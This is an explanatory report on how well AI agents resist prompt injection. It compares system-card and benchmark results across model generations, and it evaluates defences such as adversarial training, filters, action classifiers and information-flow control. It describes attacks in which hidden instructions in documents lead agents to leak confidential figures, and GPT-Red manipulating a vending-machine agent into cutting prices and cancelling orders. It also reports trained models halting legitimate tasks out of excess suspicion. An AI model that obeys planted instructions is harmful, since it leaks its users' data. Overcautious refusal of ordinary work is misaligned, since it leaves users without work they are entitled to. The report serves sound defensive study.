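| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | Gray Swan | On |
| Other companies' models on the benchmark, as Anthropic reports them | Gray Swan | Unknown, may vary |
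| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Dots against GPT-Red | OpenAI | Confirmation policy on |
| Gemini 4 Argon against groups of agents | Google | Off |

The third row shows a weakness in Anthropic's comparisons. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protections. Some of those models might perform worse without them, so the uncertainty doesn't necessarily favour Anthropic.

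Anthropic publishes the most detail. It reports results for coding, tool use, computer use and browsing, and for several of these it gives rates per attempt and per scenario, both with and without safeguards. The Fable 5.1 card also discloses an error by Gray Swan that affected earlier cards. Runs labelled "without thinking" had let the Claude 5 models think before they acted.

OpenAI used to disclose much less about injection. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 had only one section on it, a test of known attacks against connectors (the links between a model and other services). OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models did too well on it, and the Astra card includes Gray Swan's results, the workplace test and the trials with dots. The short *Safety overview* (2026)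 published alongside the card says only that Astra is "significantly more robust" to injection.

Disclosing detailed results can make a company look worse. VentureBeat's headline used the 31.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but the rate with safeguards was 0.5%. If a company had published only the lower figure, its readers would have known less about what happens when a safeguard fails.

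Outsiders can check only part of these results. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full data to the British and American institutes. This helps the companies fix weaknesses, but a company that trains on those attacks may improve its benchmark score more than its resistance to new attacks. Gray Swan publicly released the software for running the scenarios, along with 95 attacks on Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed model. Anyone who wants to test a model on the full set has to ask Gray Swan to run the test.

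## Does resistance hold as models become more capable?

An office that moves its agent to a newer model might expect it to better resist instructions that a supplier hides in an offer. A more capable model should be better at noticing that a passage is unrelated to the summary the analyst asked for, and its developer has had more time to train it against known attacks.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The attacker's goal is another task for the agent, so a model that is better at completing tasks may also be better at completing the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024, when weak models often accepted a planted goal but failed to achieve it. More capable agents also tend to get more permissions. If the purchasing office lets its agent approve payments as well as send email, a successful attack can do more damage.

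In Gray Swan's public competition, a model's family predicted its resistance better than its capability did. Comparing successive models from one company removes some of the differences between families, and Anthropic has published the most detailed results of this kind.

### Claude from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 report attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer through its screen, or browse the web. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cover the same three settings. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards, with extended thinking wherever Anthropic reports it separately:

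| Model tested | System card | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 0.3% | 28.0% | 6.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 40.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 7.0% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.7% |

Many of the changes down each column come from changes in the tests. Opus 4.5 resisted every computer-use attack reported in its own system card, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of its automated attacker, Shade. The stronger version succeeded against the same model in 28.0% of attempts.

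Similarly, in coding, Shade could no longer find successful attacks on the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a new attacker against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. Anthropic warns in the Opus 4.8 card against comparing the new coding results with earlier ones, so the rise from 0.0% for Opus 4.6 to 2.3% for Opus 4.7 is not evidence that Opus 4.7 was weaker.

The browser test changed twice. For Opus 4.5, an automated attacker made 100 attempts in each environment, and another Claude model judged whether they had worked. Anthropic reported a result of 8.0% when it released the model. The test in the Opus 4.6 card used 389 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and a program checked whether they had worked. By the time of Opus 4.8, the automated attacks almost never worked, so professional testers devised new ones in 129 environments that were more complex. The new attacks and environments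 explain much of the jump from 0.3% to 40.0%.

Comparisons between models that faced the same test are more reliable. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 in all three settings. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding, where the attack success rate tripled, and in computer use, where it rose about fifteenfold. Opus 4.8 did better in the browser, but the testers had developed those attacks on Opus 4.7, which put the older model at a disadvantage.

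The decline in resistance from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was probably real. In a one-week contest, people attacked several models without knowing which was which, and Opus 4.8 again ranked between Opus 4.7 and the weaker Sonnet 4.6. A benchmark of tool-using agents, the setting closest to the analyst's, gave the same order. Without extended thinking, the estimated chance that at least one of 100 attacks would succeed was 16.5% for Opus 4.5, 14.8% for Opus 4.6, 4.8% for Opus 4.7 and 14.4% for Opus 4.8. The benchmark had only 19 scenarios, and Anthropic has since dropped it because recent models did too well on it, so small differences mean little.

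Anthropic defends Opus 4.8 as a better compromise because it less often mistook harmless content for an attack and interrupted legitimate work. Developers can adjust how suspicious a model is, and a more capable model may be less suspicious than a weaker one. An office that upgraded to Opus 4.8 because it does better work would have got a less resistant agent in most settings.

Opus 5 reversed the decline, with attack success rates 8 to 13 times lower than those for Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 figures are identical in both cards, so the tests appear to be the same. If so, the coding and browser attacks were developed on older models, and attacks developed directly against Opus 5 might have succeeded more often. On Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks written by people, the success rate within 15 attempts fell less sharply, from 5.5% to 2.0%.

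### A smaller model that resisted more

If resistance simply grew with capability, Anthropic's largest models would be the hardest to attack. The table compares two of them, Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, with Opus 5 and the smaller Sonnet 5, again with extended thinking and no safeguards:

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.43% | 5.9% |
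| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

In the browser test, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. At least one attack worked against Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 scenarios, compared with nine for Sonnet 5. Yet in announcing Sonnet 5's results, Anthropic describes the Mythos and Opus classes as more capable. Mythos 5 also did much worse than Mythos Preview.

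When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, so Mythos 5 is not easy to attack in general. Sonnet 5 was the least resistant of the four models in computer use. Rankings differ so much between settings that there may be no single order of resistance, even among one company's models. Perhaps Sonnet 5's training included attacks more like those in the browser test, but Anthropic has not explained the difference.

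### Does it help to think longer?

Extended thinking offers another way to look at capability, because it usually makes a model better at hard tasks without changing its weights. If recognising an injection were mainly a matter of reasoning, thinking should lower the attack success rate. The table uses the results in the Opus 4.8 card. In each cell, the first figure is the rate without extended thinking and the second is the rate with it:

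| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 45.26% / 12.71% | 14.4% / 12.0% | 47.3% / 50.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10.43% / 2.34% | 0.39% / 0.46% | 41.1% / 40.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 17.44% / 7.03% | 6.21% / 7.14% | 17.8% / 31.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.03% / 0.0% | 0.39% / 0.43% | 3.7% / 5.9% |

Thinking improved resistance clearly in coding and made little difference in computer use. In the browser, it made Opus 4.8 considerably easier to attack. The number of browser scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 60 to 81 of 129, which is unlikely to be chance.

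The effect of thinking can also depend on the attacker. Thinking halved the original computer-use attacker's success rate against Sonnet 4.5, from 28.4% to 14.2%, but more than doubled the stronger attacker's rate, from 19.0% to 41.8%. On the benchmark of tool-using agents, thinking made Opus 4.6 easier to attack and Opus 4.8 harder. Anthropic could not find out why Opus 4.6 did worse with thinking, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's responses private.

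Reasoning could make a model more or less resistant to injected instructions. A model that thinks about the supplier's offer might realise that the analyst never asked it to write to the supplier, or it might conclude that sending the supplier a figure is a sensible part of handling the offer. The published rates don't show which happens, so an office shouldn't count on longer reasoning as a defence.

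### Nineteen models in the same terminal

Evidence from one company's models can't separate the effect of capability from that of the company's training methods. *INFUSE*, from October 2026, compares 19 models from six families. Each model controlled the same simple agent, which issued one terminal command at a time. The researchers combined 40 tasks, such as setting up software or organising files, with 56 attacks, with goals such as stealing credentials and installing hostile software. This produced 26,220 attacked runs without defences.

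A model's capability was a poor predictor of its resistance to injected instructions. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to have slightly lower attack success rates (correlation −0.28), but the scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation in those rates. The comparison covered 16 models and excluded GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which were among the best at the tasks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.25.

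*INFUSE* scored each attack in two ways. A language model judged whether the planted text had influenced what the agent did, and a set of simple rules looked for concrete signs of success, such as a changed password file. The average success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the rules. Some of the individual results were:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success, judge | Attack success, rules |
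|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

The last three models were equally good at the ordinary tasks, but by the judge's count, attacks succeeded more than three times as often on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as on GPT-5.4. GPT-5 was much easier to attack than the smaller GPT-5-Nano. It often treated planted instructions as a necessary step in the user's task and carried them out. It still completed 94.3% of the users' tasks under attack, so a user who looked only at the finished work would probably have been satisfied.

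The 3.2% that makes Claude Sonnet 4.6 appear to be the most resistant model is misleading, because many of its runs hit the researchers' per-run cost cap and stopped early. A run that ended before the agent acted on the supplier's request does not show that the agent resisted it. Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the more capable models in the correlation with MMLU-Pro, so its shortened runs probably make capability look more protective than it is.

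The researchers inspected 50 runs on which the judge and the rules disagreed. When only the judge flagged a run, the agent had usually begun to follow the planted instruction without finishing. When only the rules did, the agent had usually done something it would have done anyway. The judge's rate was about twice the rules' rate for the two weakest models in the table, but the two rates were almost equal for GPT-5. This fits the idea that weak models often try to follow an attacker's instructions but fail to complete them.

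Whether more capable models resist attacks better therefore depends on how attack success is scored. Across the 18 models with both scores, the share of ordinary tasks completed has almost no correlation with the judge's attack success rate (0.07), but a moderate positive correlation with the rule-based rate (0.46). By the rule-based score, more capable agents were somewhat easier to attack successfully, although with 18 models this correlation could be due to chance.

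Both scores are imperfect. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of 60 runs in which human reviewers thought the agent had complied. The researchers deliberately included many disputed runs in this check, so the judge probably does better on ordinary ones, but the 19.6% may still be too low.

Models that took more steps to complete a task when not under attack tended to be easier to attack (a correlation of about 0.50). But longer runs by the same model were no more likely to go wrong, so the extra exposure to hostile text doesn't seem to be the cause.

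The attacks' success also depended on the program around the model. When the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks on the same models inside Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, only 22.4% worked again. Some of the rest would have failed on a second try anyway, because models don't always respond the same way. But a model that does badly in a bare terminal may do better in a finished product, and the models may rank differently there.

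### Five sizes of one model

A scan by Yu and colleagues comes closer to isolating size. They tested five versions of Qwen-2.5, which have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and added one Llama model for comparison. The same 40 planted instructions, in six kinds of wording, replaced the harmless data that each model was supposed to process:

| Model | Harmless tasks done correctly | Attack success |
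|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% |

Larger Qwen models were generally easier to attack, though the trend was uneven. The drop in attack success at 14 billion parameters is small enough to be noise, and the researchers had compressed that model to fit on their hardware, which may have changed its behaviour. Attack success differed more between model families than between most model sizes. Llama-3.1 8B did the harmless tasks just as well as Qwen-2.5 7B, but attacks on it succeeded 20 percentage points less often.

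All six models are small and old, and they were tested on short artificial prompts. The scan is reasonable evidence that adding parameters doesn't produce resistance by itself, but it can't show what happens when a developer also trains a much larger model heavily to resist injection, as the leading companies now do.

### Attackers improve too

Progress in model capability improves attackers as well as agents. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, a newer Gemini model's attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios where an older model's never had. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an ambitious attempt to use this progress to improve defenses.

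OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing genuine failures, such as successful injections, and rewarded the defenders for resisting attacks while still completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on some of its largest post-training runs.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red by recreating the scenarios from Gray Swan's competition and collecting attacks on GPT-5.1 from both GPT-Red and people. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%, even though the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made, and a program can make far more than a person. The comparison therefore shows what an automated attacker can achieve, but not whether each of its attempts is more likely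 to succeed than a person's.

GPT-Red's attacks also succeeded outside the test environment. It practised on a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used what it had learned to attack the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

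OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Direct injections that imitate a model's own reasoning had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. For indirect injection, which is the supplier's method, OpenAI says Sol scored above 97% on several tests involving developer tools and browsing. The company found no loss of general ability or increase in unnecessary refusals.

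Training against GPT-Red made Sol much better at resisting GPT-Red. But according to Anthropic's published results, Sol was hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at resisting the human-written attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark. The next generation, GPT-6 Astra, improved on both models. OpenAI trained it in the same way, and its attack success rate on the enlarged benchmark was less than a third of Sol's. The training may have begun to carry over to unfamiliar attacks, or OpenAI may have changed something else.

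### Can the problem be solved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the optimistic view. It cites the browser test in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, and notes that this result required auto mode.

By December 2025, OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both thought that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Their view doesn't depend on any one model's scores. As long as a model reads the analyst's request and the supplier's offer as one sequence, training can only make it more likely to treat them differently, so a model that has ignored every attack so far could still follow the next one.

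The two positions are compatible if "solved" means something different in each. Targeted work has made successful attacks rare in some settings, but an organisation that holds classified files may need something closer to a guarantee that attacks will fail.

Anthropic's past tests give reason for caution about perfect scores. Opus 4.5 resisted every computer-use attack when it could think at length, but a stronger attacker later succeeded in 28.0% of attempts on the same model. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was nearly zero in the automated browser test, but rose to 31.5% when professional testers attacked it. When Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 results, it said it was sharing them "not to claim the problem is solved", and results in its next system card, published within three months, showed that it was not.

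Auto mode also accounts for much of Opus 5's zero attack success rate in the browser. With auto mode on, no attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 either, but 29.7% of attempts succeeded without it. The testers developed the attacks on Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well attacks developed against Opus 5 and its safeguards together would work.

Despite the pessimists' argument, at least some of the improvement in resistance is real, since newer models do much better than older ones on the same attacks. Attackers have also had to work harder to get these results. Gray Swan had to train a new version of Shade because the old one had stopped working, and even the new one failed in all 8,000 coding attempts against Mythos Preview with extended thinking.

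The evidence suggests that resistance improved mainly because of targeted training rather than general capability. The largest gains came where companies had worked specifically on injection, while model size, test scores and longer reasoning did not consistently protect models. Improvement also wasn't steady, so an office that changes models should test the new one on the office's own tasks, even if the old one did well.

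The office should also watch what else changes with the upgrade. Suppose the new model obeys hostile documents one-tenth as often as the old one, and the office, pleased with its work, gives the agent ten times as many suppliers' files to read. If the proportion of hostile files stays the same, the agent will obey just as many of them as before. If the office also lets the agent make payments, each successful attack could cost more.

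## Which protections reduce leakage, and at what cost?

The purchasing office can protect its price ceiling by changing the model, or by adding software around it that filters what the agent reads and checks its attempted actions. It can also design the whole system so that the ceiling can't reach the supplier even if the model is fooled. These protections differ widely in how much legitimate work they block, and several don't prevent leaks that involve no attacker.

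### Training the model

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The system prompt ranks first and the user's request second, while text in a tool result has no authority of its own. SecAlign, the best-known training method of this kind, shows the model a text containing a planted instruction and trains it to prefer a response that does the user's task over one that obeys the planted instruction.

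Models trained to resist injected instructions can stop partway through legitimate tasks, as *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password and to finish the job without further help. The agent needs a verification code, which it can look up with its own tools. The original model finds the code and changes the password, but the trained model stops and asks the user for it. This is probably because training penalises the model whenever it follows a planted instruction in a tool result, but seldom rewards it for following a legitimate one. Such a model might also refuse to follow the printed notes when filling in a supplier's registration form.

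RAISED is a training method meant to avoid this. The model first invents small tasks, many of which it can finish only by following legitimate guidance in a tool result. It solves them, then writes injections for the tool results without seeing the user's request. A copy of the model then trains on the same tasks, sometimes with the injections and sometimes without. At each token, the copy has to match the probabilities that the original model gave when there was no injection. If *c* is the clean context and *c′* is either the clean context or the same context with an injection, training minimises

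KL( p_original(next token | c) ‖ p_copy(next token | c′) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The copy therefore learns to act as if the injection were absent, and not to distrust tool results in general.

Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with other defences on Gemma-4-12B, a small open model. They used AgentDojo and also AgentDyn, whose tasks often require an agent to follow harmless instructions that it finds along the way:

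| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo tasks completed, under attack | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% | 60.0% | 56.1% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 61.7% | 54.6% |
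| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ (newer version of SecAlign) | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The two trained models were about equally resistant, but SecAlign++ lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 7 percentage points on AgentDojo and by 16 on AgentDyn, where distrust of tool results does the most harm. RAISED lowered it by less than 2 points on either benchmark. RAISED also reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 11.7% to 0.5% for Nemotron-3-Nano, another open model, and from 5.8% to 0.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, which was more resistant to begin with.

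The defences that only rearrange the prompt are easy to install but gave Gemma little or no protection. They can also reduce performance when there is no attack. Prompt Sandwiching lowered Gemma's score on BFCL, a benchmark of ordinary tool use, from 57.0% to 33.0%.

All the attacks in this comparison were fixed in advance. Meta SecAlign, from the same family as SecAlign++, also did well against a fixed attack, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search then defeated it in 96% of scenarios. RAISED's 1% may likewise not hold against a determined attacker. Dhouib and colleagues present RAISED as one layer among several and say it doesn't replace access control or least privilege.

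### Filters and action checks

A filter on incoming text examines each tool result before the model reads it, and a check on outgoing actions examines each tool call before the program runs it. Neither requires changing the model, so an office can add them to a model that somebody else trained.

PromptGuard 2 is a filter of the first kind. It more than halved the attack success rate on AgentDojo and did not reduce task completion when there was no attack. Under attack, however, the agent completed only 42.9% of its tasks, compared with 64.0% without the filter, probably because blocking a suspicious tool result also removes the legitimate information in it. If the office's filter discarded the supplier's whole file because of one hidden passage, the ceiling would be safer, but the analyst would get no summary of the offer.

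Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, worked better in its coding test than in its computer-use test. In the coding test of Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, the probes cut the attack success rate by about 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%. In the computer-use test, they cut the rate by 28%, from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight.

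Auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, did much better in the browser test:

| Model, with extended thinking | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
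| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Two layers can achieve far more than either alone, but how much more depends on whether they miss the same attacks. The probability that an attack gets past both is

P(filter misses) × P(action check misses, given that the filter missed)

Suppose a filter and an action check each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If half the attacks that get past the filter also get past the action check, 5% get past both. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past and the second layer adds no protection.

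Filtering incoming data and checking outgoing actions, as Anthropic does, makes the two layers less likely to fail together. It doesn't make their failures statistically independent, though Anthropic argues that they are independent because the layers act at different points. A planted request that resembles routine purchasing work could get past the filter, and the resulting email could get past the action check for the same reason. An attacker who can practise against both layers will also keep the attacks that get past both.

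About 406 of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. If the probes missed 30% of the working attacks in the browser, as they did in coding, the classifier must have missed fewer than 1% of the attacks that got past them. That would be impressive, but Anthropic doesn't report the classifier's results separately, so outsiders can't test whether the two fail independently by comparing the combined miss rate with the product of the separate ones. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions, so we can't tell how much it interferes with legitimate work.

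### Following information through the system

Filters and trained models must detect an attack to stop it. Information-flow control instead tracks where each piece of information came from and who may receive it, and blocks forbidden transfers regardless of the model's output.

The idea comes from computers that hold classified files. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organisation MITRE set out two rules for such systems, usually summarised as "no read up" and "no write down". Under the first, a user with Secret clearance can't open a Top Secret file. Under the second, a program that has read a Top Secret file can't write to a Secret one, because it might copy Top Secret material into it. The second rule never requires anyone to judge whether the new text contains a secret. It guards against a program that works for a cleared user but may not be trustworthy, such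 as an agent that reads suppliers' files.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the idea to agents. Their system, built at Microsoft, gives every piece of data two labels. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. In the purchasing office, the labels could be:

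| Data | Who may read it | Trusted source? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Restricted memo | The analyst and four colleagues | Yes |
| Supplier's file | Everyone in the company, and the supplier | No |
| Anything that draws on both documents | The analyst and four colleagues | No |

The labels come from the document store and the program around the model, so text inside a document can't change them. The last row follows from two rules for combining labels. Only people who may read every source may read the result, so the program takes the overlap of the two lists:

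readers(summary) = readers(memo) ∩ readers(supplier's file)

The result also counts as trusted only if every source does. The program can't detect which parts of the context the model used, so it treats all of them as used.

When the agent tries to email its summary, the program checks whether every recipient is a permitted reader. Several members of the project team are not, so the program blocks the email. If the agent obeys the hidden request and writes to the supplier instead, the same check blocks that email. Disguising the ceiling wouldn't help, because the check compares recipients with labels and doesn't search the message text.

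Costa and colleagues add a rule that untrusted data must not influence a consequential action, such as a payment. If the office counts sending email as consequential, an agent that has read the supplier's file can't send any email, even to the four colleagues who are allowed to read the memo. Applied this simply, the rules protect the ceiling but also prevent the agent from completing the analyst's request.

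Their planner, FIDES, recovers some of the lost work by keeping documents out of the main model's context. The program stores the supplier's file as a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The main model can use a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the file, then pass the summary to the email tool without reading it, so the hidden request never reaches the model that chooses the recipients. Because the summary of the offer uses only the supplier's file, the whole team may receive it, while a separate summary of the memo can go to the five people on the list.

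A planted passage can still corrupt the summary, for instance by making the offer look better than it is. When the main model's next step depends on what a document contains, it can send the second model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the supplier proposes a meeting. The answer still comes from an untrusted file, but one bit leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a planning model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it. A quarantined model extracts values from outside text but can't send instructions back to the planner. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks every tool call against a policy. A planted passage can therefore change a value, such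 as a delivery date, but not the program.

### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent fell for 152 injections. With the policy checks on, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES fell for any. The price was a large number of unfinished tasks, even with no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
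| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Some of these losses came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing the names of variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Current models would presumably do better still. Other failures were by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids, so a better model wouldn't help.

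The zero also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so every place where hostile text could appear was labelled in advance. A real office has to decide for itself which text to trust. If it trusted every file in its own document store, and the supplier's offer was saved there, the checks would treat the hidden request as the company's own text.

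An agent's actions can also reveal restricted information. Suppose the agent asks suppliers for a lower price only when their offer exceeds the ceiling. A supplier that gets this request learns that its offer was too high, although the email contains nothing from the memo. Costa and colleagues chose not to block these indirect flows, because that would essentially mean forbidding the agent from taking any public action after reading something secret.

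In May 2026, Microsoft announced that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for FIDES, but according to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, that support doesn't yet cover every tool.

CaMeL has drawbacks because the planner can't look at a tool's output before deciding how to use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers had to document the format of every tool's output in advance, which it describes as a modest, one-time job. Planning without seeing outputs is harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL wrote plans that averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo, because each plan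 had to allow for many possible states of the screen.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that checks the agent's program before it runs. The agent writes code in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can work out which files and network connections each piece of code is able to use. The contents of a classified file arrive in a sealed container, and the agent's code can transform them only with functions that can't write a file, contact a server or print anything. The compiler rejects code that breaks this rule, so none of it runs.

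Even the main model never receives the classified text, which matters to an organisation whose agent runs on another company's servers. If the analyst's agent had to summarise the memo, it would pass the sealed container to a trusted model on the office's own machines and receive a sealed summary. The analyst could read the summary on screen, but the agent would receive only asterisks in its place.

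Odersky and colleagues tested this in a software project containing API keys and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with ten injections and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain the secrets directly. With the containers, neither model's output included a secret in any of 131 trials. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Sonnet also completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with the containers, compared with 83.3% without them, and MiniMax completed 90.0%, compared with 88.3%. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's gain is partly an artefact, because the unprotected version often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

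They also ran their design on AgentDojo and set the results beside CaMeL's published figures. The table gives the share of user tasks completed:

| Model and design | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, type-checked | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
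| o4-mini-high, type-checked | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

Attacks succeeded once in 963 runs against each design with o4-mini-high, and never with Gemini. The success against the type-checked design was a scoring quirk, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review containing the attacker's recommendation. Odersky and colleagues' design had a completion rate about 29 percentage points lower than the other design's on workspace tasks with o4-mini-high, although they call the two designs' utility comparable. The comparison didn't include an unprotected agent, so it can't show how much either design reduced task completion.

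The compiler's guarantee has limits too. It doesn't cover what an outside program does after the agent starts it, or leaks through signals such as how long a calculation takes. It also doesn't ensure that the agent's answer is correct.

### Several defences against one leak

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, compared defences on the same leak. An agent held a made-up secret and had to summarise a web page. Planted text that openly tried to obtain the secret never worked on GPT-4o, but text that made the leak look like part of the task succeeded in 40% of attempts. They then tried several defences against the second kind of text, on an agent that used Llama-3.1-8B:

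| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Outside text in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| List of permitted destinations | 0% |
| Split between planning and reading | 0% |

The first three rows come from a single run each, and Rahman and Kim draw no conclusions from their order. SecAlign blocked all 20 attempts at an ordinary injection that always succeeded against the unprotected model, so it was working as intended. It failed on planted text that looked like part of the job. Its makers trained it on text tasks, not for agents with tools, so this is a failure to generalise to a new setting.

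The two zeros follow from the designs. A list of permitted destinations blocks every other address, whatever the message contains. The split design gives the page to one model and the secret to another, so neither sees both. The experiment therefore confirms that these defences work as designed, but provides little evidence of how they would perform in a more complicated system. The split design still produced a good summary for nine of ten harmless pages, but the sample is small and the task suited the design, because the agent could plan its work without knowing what the page contained.

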